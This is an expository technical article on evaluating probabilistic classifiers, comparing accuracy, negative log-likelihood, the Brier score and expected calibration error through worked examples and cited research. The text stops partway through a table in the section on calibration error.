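# Reporting Accuracy, Negative Log-Likelihood and Calibration Error Together for Probabilistic Classifiers

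## What a classifier's probabilities are for, and why accuracy cannot judge them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph "cat" or "ship". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which give a probability to every class on the list. Researchers mostly compare classifiers by accuracy, the share of cases in which the most probable class is the right one. The probabilities can be poor even when accuracy is high, so researchers also use other measures, chiefly negative log-likelihood, the Brier score and expected calibration error. Each measure leaves something out, so the choice of which to report can decide which classifier looks best.

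### From scores to a predicted distribution

The last layer of a network computes one number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the $K$ results sum to one. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities are the predicted distribution for the input. The largest, 0.67, is the confidence, and its class is the predicted class.

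Researchers measure accuracy by counting how often the predicted class matches the label on a test set, which is a set of labelled inputs not used in training. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, is a standard benchmark of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels and belonging to one of ten classes. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class.

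### What people do with the probabilities

One use of a classifier's probabilities is to decide when a person or another system should take over. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a diagnostic network that should pass control to doctors when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network cannot confidently predict whether the road is clear. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a language model's answer stands if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise the question goes to a human. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers alone, and risk is the error rate on those questions. Someone who sets the threshold at 0.95 presumably expects a risk of 5% or less, but that expectation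 is sound only if answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right 95% of the time.

Probabilities also matter when one kind of mistake is worse than another. Suppose a classifier has to label each case positive or negative, and $p$ is its probability for positive. Labelling the case positive risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of $(1-p)$ times the cost of a false alarm. Labelling it negative risks a miss, at an expected cost of $p$ times the cost of a miss. The positive label is the cheaper choice when $p$ exceeds

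$$\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, consider a case where a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, so the threshold for predicting positive is 4/5, or 0.8. Applying this threshold to inaccurate probabilities can lead to the more costly label. Suppose the classifier gives 0.9 to a group of cases of which only 70% are positive. The rule labels them all positive, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 per case, when the negative label would have cost 0.7.

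A third use is to combine the classifier's output with other evidence, which a class label alone does not allow. Guo and colleagues point out that engineers improve speech recognition by combining the network's output with a language model, which supplies probabilities for sequences of words. Users can also adjust the probabilities for how common the classes are. Silva Filho and colleagues consider a classifier that learned from equal numbers of positives and negatives but now works where positives are four times as common as negatives. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a positive by four. A case with a predicted probability of 0.3, which is odds of 3 to 7, now has odds of 12 to 7, or a probability of about 0.63. The threshold on the original predicted probability for calling a case positive drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

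### Accuracy depends only on which class comes first

The label is enough when every mistake is equally bad, the classifier must always answer, and the user has no other information. The best policy is then to choose the most probable class, and accuracy measures how well that policy does. In other situations, accuracy discards most of what the classifier produced. In a ten-class problem, a correct prediction made with a confidence of 0.11, and just under 0.10 on each of the other classes, adds as much to accuracy as one made with a confidence of 1.

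For the same reason, the probabilities can change a great deal without changing accuracy. Doubling the logits in the small example above, to 4, 2 and 0, raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87, and halving the original logits lowers it to 0.51, but the same class stays on top. In general, if a function keeps the order of the logits for every input, the most probable class stays the same, because the softmax also keeps that order. Accuracy on any test set is therefore unchanged. Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020), in *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*, built a family of corrections on this principle. Its simplest member is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number.

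Accuracy depends only on which class ranks first, so a correction can reorder the other classes without changing it. In *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, Zhan and Shen (2026) tested an existing method on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The method applies one learned function, which should always increase, to every logit. In four of ten runs, the function decreased over a range that held between 32% and 55% of the test logits, reversing the order of many lower-ranked classes. The leading logits lay far above that range, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stayed the same. A correction that changes the top-ranked class can affect accuracy. Histogram binning, which replaces probabilities with observed frequencies from held-out data, raised the test error on CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, from 20.78% to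 22.22%.

### Calibration and discrimination

Weather forecasters faced the problem of judging probabilities long before machine learning researchers did. Silva Filho and colleagues quote the UK Met Office's explanation that an 80% chance of rain means it should rain on about 80% of the days given that forecast, over a long run. A forecaster whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies is calibrated. A single dry day after an 80% forecast does not prove the forecast wrong, since the claim is about the whole group of days. Their survey also reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat too low.

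Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If it rains on 60 days out of 200, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says "90%" on 50 of the days, 45 of which are wet, and "10%" on the other 150, 15 of which are wet. This forecaster is also calibrated, but separates the wet days from the dry ones. The ability to separate inputs with different outcomes is called discrimination.

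Forecasts can also discriminate without being calibrated. If the colleague said "60%" and "40%" on the same two groups of days, the forecasts would separate the groups as well as before, but the probabilities would be wrong. Anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes could correct them by reading "60%" as 90% and "40%" as 10%. Such a correction wouldn't help the forecaster who says "30%" every day, because identical forecasts give no way to tell one day from another.

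A classifier can fail in the same way as that constant forecaster. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes ten images, seven of them cats, and a classifier that predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 every time. It is right seven times in ten, which matches its confidence, but it does not distinguish the cats from the other images. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, note more generally that a model which always outputs the overall class frequencies is calibrated in the full sense, whatever the data.

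With more than two classes, calibration in the full sense concerns the whole predicted distribution. Among images given probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for toad, the true classes should occur in those proportions. Much of the literature checks only confidence, meaning whether the predicted class is right 70% of the time when its probability is 0.7. Silva Filho and colleagues stress that this is a much weaker condition, and that the difference is sometimes missed in later papers.

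### How neural networks came to be overconfident

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this no longer held for the networks of their day. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate but overconfident, with average confidence well above its accuracy. The expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 4.85% for LeNet and 16.53% for the ResNet. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the errors were 3.02% and 4.60%.

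Guo and colleagues explain miscalibration by the way networks learn. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that shrinks as the probability of the correct class grows. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the penalty further only by raising its confidence, and it carries that confidence over to new images, where it makes more mistakes. In one of their CIFAR-100 runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on the test images got worse, so accuracy alone would have shown only improvement. They also linked miscalibration to deeper and wider networks and to weaker regularisation (the techniques that restrain a network from fitting its training data too closely), though they did not claim to have shown causation.

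Later designs corrected this only in part. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) examined the leading image classifiers of the time and found that the newest were among the best calibrated, notably those without convolutions, the sliding filters used in LeNet and ResNet. Within a family, however, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on data like their training data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the newer models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ImageNet, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 against 0.038).

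The original problem persists in the networks that researchers still use as test cases. Zhan and Shen trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). These networks were also overconfident, with an average calibration error of 3.13% before any correction.

### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

We can compare the measures on an invented example. Three classifiers, A, B and C, each sort the same 1,000 test images into ten classes, and each gets 900 right. A's confidence is always 0.99 and B's is always 0.90. C's is 0.99 on 800 images, of which it gets 792 right, and 0.54 on the other 200, of which it gets 108 right. Each classifier divides the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes. When a classifier is wrong, each of those nine is the true class equally often.

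| Classifier | Images | Confidence | Correct | Share correct | Probability of each other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.99 | 900 | 90% | 0.0011 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.90 | 900 | 90% | 0.0111 |
| C, easier images | 800 | 0.99 | 792 | 99% | 0.0011 |
| C, harder images | 200 | 0.54 | 108 | 54% | 0.0511 |

All three classifiers are 90% accurate. A is overconfident by nine percentage points on every image. B and C are both calibrated, but B gives every image the same confidence, like the forecaster who says "30%" every day, while C separates out a group of 200 images that contains 92 of its 100 mistakes.

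Suppose a person can check any image, always correctly, at a cost of 1, and each mistake nobody catches costs 20. C is then the most useful of the three. Checking an image is worth the money when the chance of a mistake times 20 exceeds 1, so the person should check every image with a confidence below 0.95. With A, the person checks no images, and the 100 mistakes cost 2,000. With B, the person checks all of them, which costs 1,000. With C, the person checks the 200 harder images, which costs 200, and the 8 mistakes left among the easier ones cost 160, for a total of 360.

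The ordering of the classifiers depends on the prices. If a mistake costs only 5, the threshold falls to 0.8 and the rule checks nothing from A or B, so A and B each cost 500, while C costs 240. If a mistake costs less than about 2.2, no check is worth its price and all three cost the same. People who publish a classifier rarely know the prices its users will face, so they need a score that depends only on the probabilities and the true labels.

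## Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are the two standard scores that depend only on the predicted distributions and the true labels. Each averages a penalty over the test images, so lower is better. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán et al., 2020) describes them as the most common choices for measuring accuracy and calibration together in one number. On either score, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities does best on average by reporting exactly those. The two scores penalise confident mistakes to different degrees, and they can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

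### The two formulas

Suppose there are $N$ test images and $K$ classes. Let $p_{nk}$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ on image $n$, and let $y_n$ be the correct class of that image. Then

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_{n,y_n}.$$

An image adds no penalty if its correct class has a probability of 1. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, and each further tenfold decrease adds another 2.30. NLL is also called log loss, cross-entropy or the logarithmic score. Raising $e$ to minus the NLL gives the geometric mean of the probabilities on the correct classes, which is easier to interpret. For example, an NLL of 0.689 corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.50.

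The Brier score comes from weather forecasting, where Brier proposed it in 1950. Let $o_{nk}$ be 1 if $k$ is the correct class of image $n$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{nk} - o_{nk})^2.$$

Suppose a classifier predicts 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for toad. If the image is a cat, the NLL penalty is 0.357 and the Brier penalty is $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.14$. If it is a toad, the penalties are 2.303 and 1.34. NLL has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty is at most 2, when the classifier gives all its probability to one wrong class.

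NLL depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the Brier score also depends on how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes. If the classifier had given 0.7 to cat, 0.3 to dog and 0 to toad, and the correct class were cat, the NLL penalty would still be 0.357, but the Brier penalty would rise from 0.14 to 0.18.

### Why the true probabilities score best

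A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to Good in 1952.

To prove that NLL is strictly proper, suppose the true probabilities for some kind of image are $q_1, \dots, q_K$ and the forecaster reports $p_1, \dots, p_K$. The expected penalty is $-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$, and an honest forecaster's is $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$. The sums run over the classes with $q_k > 0$. Because $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$, the difference between them satisfies

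$$\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k} \;\ge\; -\sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = 1 - \sum_k p_k \;\ge\; 0.$$

The difference is zero only if $p_k = q_k$ for every class that can occur. Those probabilities sum to one, so the report gives every other class probability zero and equals the true distribution. Statisticians call the difference the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The proof for the Brier score is shorter still. Class $k$ is the correct one with probability $q_k$, so its expected contribution is

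$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

The last term does not depend on the report. The first term is zero only when $p_k = q_k$, so the expected score is lowest when the report matches the true probabilities in every class.

Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose 70% of images of a certain kind are cats, 20% are dogs and 10% are toads. The table gives the expected scores of four reported distributions.

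| Report (cat, dog, toad) | Expected accuracy | Expected NLL | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 (true) | 70% | 0.802 | 0.460 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 70% | 0.972 | 0.525 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 70% | 1.088 | 0.659 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 70% | infinite | 0.600 |

All four reports put cat on top, so they have the same accuracy. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) uses a classifier like the one in the last row, which puts all its probability on the most likely class, to show that a classifier can have the best possible accuracy and arbitrarily bad calibration. No report can have an expected accuracy above 70%, because expected accuracy is the true frequency of the top class. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) proves this in general, provided that a fixed rule breaks ties.

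Some scores that look reasonable are not proper, such as one minus the probability assigned to the correct class. In the same example, reporting the true probabilities would give an expected penalty of 0.46, while reporting 1 for cat would give 0.30. A forecaster would therefore do better by exaggerating, and a researcher who picked classifiers by this score would favour overconfident ones.

There are infinitely many strictly proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery prove that each corresponds to a strictly convex function of the true probabilities, or a strictly concave one when lower scores are better, as here. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the first general result of this kind, in 1956. The function gives the expected score of a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, which is $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$ (Shannon's entropy) for NLL and $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$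 for the Brier score. Propriety alone therefore does not determine which score to use, or which of two classifiers is better when both are imperfect, as real ones are.

### The scores of A, B and C

The three invented classifiers each get 900 of 1,000 images right, but they differ on both scores. The table gives the penalty for a correctly classified image, the penalty for a misclassified one, and the average penalty.

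| Classifier | NLL, right | NLL, wrong | Average NLL | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Average Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 6.80 | **0.689** | 0.0001 | 1.98 | **0.198** |
| B | 0.105 | 4.50 | **0.545** | 0.011 | 1.79 | **0.189** |
| C, easier images | 0.010 | 6.80 | 0.078 | 0.0001 | 1.98 | 0.020 |
| C, harder images | 0.616 | 2.97 | 1.701 | 0.235 | 1.21 | 0.685 |
| C, all images | | | **0.403** | | | **0.153** |

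A's NLL is about 0.095 lower than B's on each of the 900 correct images but 2.30 higher on each of the 100 mistakes, so B has the lower average NLL. C makes eight mistakes at a confidence of 0.99, each with the same penalty as one of A's, but makes its other 92 at a confidence of only 0.54. B and C are both calibrated, so the gap between their scores comes from discrimination, which proper scores also reward.

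A, B and C rank in the same order on both scores, but the gaps between them differ. From A to B, NLL falls by 21% and the Brier score by only 5%. From B to C, they fall by 26% and 19%. Almost all of A's NLL (0.680 of 0.689) comes from its 100 mistakes. Raising the confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the NLL of each mistake by about half, but its Brier score by only about 11%, because B's mistakes are already close to the maximum Brier penalty of 2.

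### When the two scores disagree

Because NLL is unbounded, one image can determine which of two classifiers has the lower NLL. Suppose classifiers X and Y are tested on 100 images with two classes. X gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 99 images and 0.000001 on the last one. Y gives it a probability of 0.87 on all 100.

| Classifier | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
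| X | 99% | 0.148 | 0.020 |
| Y | 100% | 0.139 | 0.034 |

Y is better on NLL and X is better on the Brier score. X's single mistake adds 13.8 to its total NLL penalty, while its other 99 images together add 1.0. If X had given the correct class a probability of 0.00001 on that image instead of 0.000001, its NLL would be 0.125 and it would be better than Y on both scores. Its Brier score would stay the same to three decimal places, since the penalty for that image is almost exactly 2 either way.

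Either verdict can be defended. X gave the last image's labelled class a probability of one in a million. If the label is correct, this is strong evidence that X's extreme probabilities can't be trusted, and a user who relies on them could make a very serious mistake. But test sets contain labelling errors. If this label is wrong, X was right about the image, and NLL has ranked the classifiers on the basis of a labelling error. The Brier score limits the effect of any one label.

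### Proper scores as averages over decisions

The disagreement has a more exact explanation in terms of the decisions from the previous section. In a two-class problem, a user who wants the cheapest label chooses "positive" when the probability $s$ of a positive exceeds a threshold $t$, the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If we scale the two costs to sum to one, a false alarm costs $t$ and a miss costs $1-t$. The loss on one case is then

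$$L_t(s, y) = \begin{cases} 1-t & \text{if the case is positive and } s < t, \\ t & \text{if the case is negative and } s \ge t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that every proper score for two classes, under mild technical conditions, is a weighted total of these losses over all thresholds:

$$S(s, y) = \int_0^1 w(t)\, L_t(s, y)\, dt.$$

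The weight $w(t)$ is never negative and expresses how much a decision with threshold $t$ counts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that the score is strictly proper if the weight is positive at almost every threshold, and that different proper scores often rank the same forecasts differently.

For a positive case, the loss is $1-t$ at every threshold above $s$ and zero below it. A weight of 2 at every threshold gives

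$$\int_s^1 2(1-t)\,dt = (1-s)^2,$$

which is the Brier penalty if we count only the probability of a positive. (Counting both classes doubles the penalty, and the weight becomes 4.) A weight of $1/(t(1-t))$ gives

$$\int_s^1 \frac{1-t}{t(1-t)}\,dt = \int_s^1 \frac{dt}{t} = -\ln s,$$

which is the NLL penalty. The error rate, one minus accuracy, also fits the formula. As *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) notes, its whole weight sits at the threshold of 1/2, where both kinds of mistake cost the same. Accuracy is therefore blind to every decision with unequal costs, and for that reason it is not strictly proper.

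The weight for NLL grows without limit as the threshold $t$ approaches 0 or 1. If we count the correct class as the positive one, the NLL for X's one bad image is the integral of $1/t$ from 0.000001 to 1. Two thirds of that total comes from thresholds below 0.01, where a miss is penalized more than 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. The same thresholds contribute only 2% of the image's Brier penalty.

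Whether X or Y suits a user better depends on the user's decision threshold. At thresholds between 0.000001 and 0.87, X misses one image in 100 and Y misses none. Between 0.87 and 0.99, X misses one and Y misses all 100. Above 0.99, both miss every image. Which is better overall depends on how much weight each range gets. Under the Brier score's weights, X gains 0.0166 over Y in the upper range and loses 0.0098 in the lower one, so X scores better. Under NLL's weights, X gains 0.128 and loses 0.137, so Y scores better.

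NLL weights all cost ratios evenly on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss is $t/(1-t)$, and a small change in its logarithm is $dt/(t(1-t))$, which is the weight for NLL. Ratios between 1 and 10 therefore count as much as ratios between 10 and 100, or between 100,000 and a million. The Brier score weights all thresholds evenly, so cost ratios above 100 or below 1/100 together get about 2% of its weight.

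The representation covers two classes, but the Brier score for $K$ classes is a sum of $K$ two-class scores, one for each question "is it class $k$?", so the same interpretation applies to each class. NLL for more than two classes does not split this way, although the proof of propriety above holds for any number of classes.

People who know something about the costs can choose the weights themselves. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) develops an unevenly weighted version for medical risk models, where a missed disease usually does more harm than an unnecessary test. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts that Hand arrived at the same family of scores independently. Hand used it to criticise the area under the ROC curve, a popular measure of how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives. For a calibrated classifier, the area under the curve also averages decision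 losses, but over a distribution of cost ratios that few users would choose.

Computing $L_t$ only requires knowing whether the probability exceeds $t$. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses this to score language models whose providers hide the probabilities. For each question, the method draws a threshold at random, shifts the score of one answer by a matching amount, and observes which answer the model returns. Multiplying the loss by the weight gives an unbiased estimate of any strictly proper score of this form. For the Brier score, the random threshold adds at most 1/3 to the variance per question. For NLL, a positive case with probability $p$ adds $1/p - 1 - \ln^2 p$, which is about 78 at $p = 0.01$ and about a million at $p = 0.000001$. Confident mistakes dominate the variance too, so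 estimating NLL can take far more questions than estimating the Brier score.

### Do the built-in weights suit anyone?

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, turn Schervish's result into a test for evaluation measures. They call a measure decision-aligned with a family of decisions if, for some fixed weighting of those decisions, it ranks any two sets of predictions in the same order as their average usefulness. NLL, the Brier score and accuracy pass for cost-sensitive two-class decisions. Expected calibration error fails under every weighting, because the same change to one prediction can raise or lower it depending on the other predictions in the group, whereas the usefulness of a decision about one patient doesn't depend on the predictions for other patients.

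In a second family of decision problems, the user picks the $k$ cases most likely to be positive, as a recommender system does. None of the usual measures passes the test for this family. Only the selected cases matter to the user, but NLL and the Brier score also depend on the probabilities assigned to the others.

Schneider and colleagues also argue that the weights behind the common scores are "pathological". NLL puts unlimited weight on cases where one kind of mistake barely matters, so always predicting the same label would be good enough. The Brier score treats every threshold as equally likely, and accuracy assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. They propose choosing a plausible weighting first and computing the score from it, and they recommend reporting several such scores for different kinds of decision.

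The criticism of accuracy is hard to dispute, since different errors rarely have exactly equal costs. The criticism of the Brier score and NLL is weaker. A benchmark serves users whose costs are unknown, and it is defensible to represent that uncertainty by spreading weight evenly over thresholds, as the Brier score does, or over cost ratios on a logarithmic scale, as NLL does. The objection to NLL is strongest for extreme cost ratios, because NLL gives a ratio of a million to one as much weight as an everyday one.

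Their experiments support the point that a good score need not mean good decisions. They ranked ten two-class classifiers on each of five datasets, once by each measure and once by how useful the resulting decisions were, and repeated this on 100 resampled test sets. As expected, the new measures agreed best with the decisions they were designed for. A harder test used forecasts of wind power, where an operator bids on the electricity market only if the forecast is certain enough. That is a regression problem, so it bears on classifiers only indirectly. The median rank correlation with the operator's earnings was −0.16 for NLL, −0.24 for expected calibration error and 0.16 for the new measures, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained zero for every measure, including the two new ones (−0.16 to 0.38 and −0.11 to 0.42). The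 experiments therefore give reason for caution about generic scores, but they don't prove that the new measures work.

### Wrong predictions that outscore right ones

With three or more classes, a wrong prediction can get a better score than a right one. Suppose class 1 is correct, and compare two predicted distributions.

| Predicted distribution | Predicted class | NLL penalty | Brier penalty |
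|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.51, 0 | 2 (wrong) | 0.713 | 0.520 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 (right) | 1.079 | 0.653 |

Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, regard this as a defect. They argue that a classifier's main purpose is to choose the right class, so every correct prediction should score better than every incorrect one. They call a score with this property "superior" and prove that neither NLL nor the Brier score is superior when there are more than two classes.

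To fix this, they add a fixed penalty to the score of every wrong prediction. The penalty equals the worst score a correct prediction can get, which happens when the classifier spreads its probability evenly across all $K$ classes. This is $(K-1)/K$ for the Brier score and $\ln K$ for NLL. With three classes, the wrong prediction in the table rises to 1.187 on the penalised Brier score and 1.812 on the penalised NLL, while the correct one stays at 0.653 and 1.079.

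The penalised scores remain strictly proper because the penalty is a multiple of the zero-or-one loss behind accuracy, which is proper, and adding a proper score to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper score. This depends on how ties are handled, as Ahmadian showed in the later paper. If every class tied for first place counts as correct, a forecaster can avoid the penalty by giving all classes the same probability, and with a large enough penalty this forecast scores better than the true probabilities.

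Ahmadian and colleagues tested the scores on nine datasets of sensor readings and similar time series. They trained convolutional networks and used each score to choose which version of a network to keep. They report that choosing with the penalised scores gave a higher F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

Ahmadian has since shown that a much smaller penalty is enough. The best-scoring wrong prediction splits its probability evenly between the correct class and one other, which gives a Brier score of 1/2 and an NLL of $\ln 2$. The added penalty only has to exceed the gap between that score and the score of the worst correct prediction, which is $(K-2)/(2K)$ for the Brier score and $\ln(K/2)$ for NLL. With ten classes, the Brier threshold is 0.4, compared with the 0.9 proposed in 2024. With two classes, both thresholds are zero because a wrong prediction can't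 score better than a correct one.

Ahmadian also ran a new experiment on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, with four training conditions per dataset and five seeds each. Networks chosen with the smaller Brier penalty had an F1 score 0.0036 lower on average than those chosen with the original one (95% interval for the difference −0.0092 to 0.0020), which is too small a difference to distinguish from noise. The experiment also could not show whether the ordering of right and wrong predictions was responsible for any benefit, because a comparison score meant to lack that ordering turned out to have it.

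The ranking by NLL and the Brier score is reasonable because they measure the quality of the probabilities, and the first distribution in the table gave the correct class 0.49, while the second gave it 0.34. The second is right only because it divided the rest evenly between two other classes. If a user should act when the probability of class 1 is above 0.4, the first distribution leads to the correct action and the second does not. If the user must instead name one class, and all mistakes are equally bad, the second distribution is better and accuracy is the right measure.

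The penalty also adds no information to a report that already includes accuracy. Averaged over a test set, the penalised Brier score is the ordinary Brier score plus the penalty times the error rate. A, B and C all have an error rate of 10%, so the 2024 penalty adds 0.09 to each and leaves their order unchanged. A reader who has accuracy and the Brier score can calculate the penalised score for any penalty, but can't recover either of them from the penalised score alone.

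### Conventions that change the numbers

Two papers can report different Brier scores for the same predictions. Many papers sum the squared differences over the classes, as here, while others divide that sum by the number of classes. With ten classes, C's score is 0.153 under the first convention and 0.0153 under the second. With 1,000 classes, no classifier can score above 0.002 under the second convention. For two-class problems, some papers use only the probability of the positive class, which halves the summed score, so X's 0.020 becomes 0.010. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, point out that one column of probabilities and two complementary columns carry the same information but give different scores.

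A reader can often work out the convention from the score of a classifier that gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, this classifier has a Brier score of 0.9 if summed over classes or 0.09 if also divided by the number of classes, and an NLL of 2.303 with natural logarithms.

Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies NLL by a constant. A's 0.689 becomes 0.994 bits with base 2 and 0.299 with base 10. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), for example, divides by $\ln 2$ to get bits. The base doesn't affect the ranking of classifiers within one paper, but comparisons across papers can mislead if the bases differ.

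Such mistakes occur in published work. Ahmadian found that a table in the paper on superior scoring rules contains base-10 values, although the paper's penalty uses natural logarithms. The code released with that paper also divided the Brier score by the number of classes but not the penalty. With ten classes, this makes the penalty ten times too heavy, so the score mostly reflects the number of errors. The pseudocode in the 2024 version divides both.

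If the correct class has a probability of exactly zero on even one image, the NLL of the whole test set is infinite. The softmax function never gives an exact zero in theory, but rounding can produce one. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens when a logit is about 17 below the largest one. Many programs therefore replace zeros with a small constant, and the choice of constant can change which model has the lower NLL. Suppose X had given the correct class exactly zero on its one bad image. Its NLL would be 0.125 with a constant of 0.00001, which is better than Y's 0.139, but 0.171 with a constant of 0.0000001, which is worse. Computing the logarithm directly from the logits, as $z_y - \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, usually avoids the problem. Where only rounded probabilities are available, a paper should state the constant and the number of images it affected.

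Some authors rescale a score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper, although for the Brier score the problem becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. They also warn against comparing scores from different sets of cases, because some sets are harder to predict than others. For example, an NLL of 0.4 on CIFAR-100 may come from a better classifier than an NLL of 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

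## Expected calibration error and its estimation

NLL and the Brier score improve when a classifier becomes better calibrated or better at separating easy inputs from hard ones, and neither score shows which of the two happened. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It is easy to interpret, and it is the calibration metric that most papers report. But calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so ECE depends on how the groups are chosen and how many predictions each one contains.

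### The computation

For each test image, we need the confidence and whether the predicted class was right. We then divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ intervals, called bins, and sort the images into them by confidence. Most deep learning papers use 15 bins of equal width. For each bin $B_m$ we compute the mean confidence and the accuracy, take the absolute difference, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ images:

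$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Pavlovic works through an example with nine images and five bins. Two of the bins are empty.

| Bin | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The ECE is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.2) / 9 = 0.104. The same nine predictions would give 0.049 with a single bin and 0.176 with ten bins. One image has a confidence of exactly 0.70, which is a bin edge when there are ten bins. If we put that image in the upper bin instead of the lower one, the ten-bin ECE rises to 0.236.

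Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE on a given set of predictions. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin offset each other, and a split can reduce this offsetting but not increase it. For example, suppose half the images have a confidence of 0.94 and are right 99% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 94% of the time. Both confidences are off by five percentage points. But with 15 equal-width bins, all the images fall in the last bin, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.965, so the ECE is zero.

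The calculation is short for the three invented classifiers.

| Classifier | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.90 | **0.09** |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0** |
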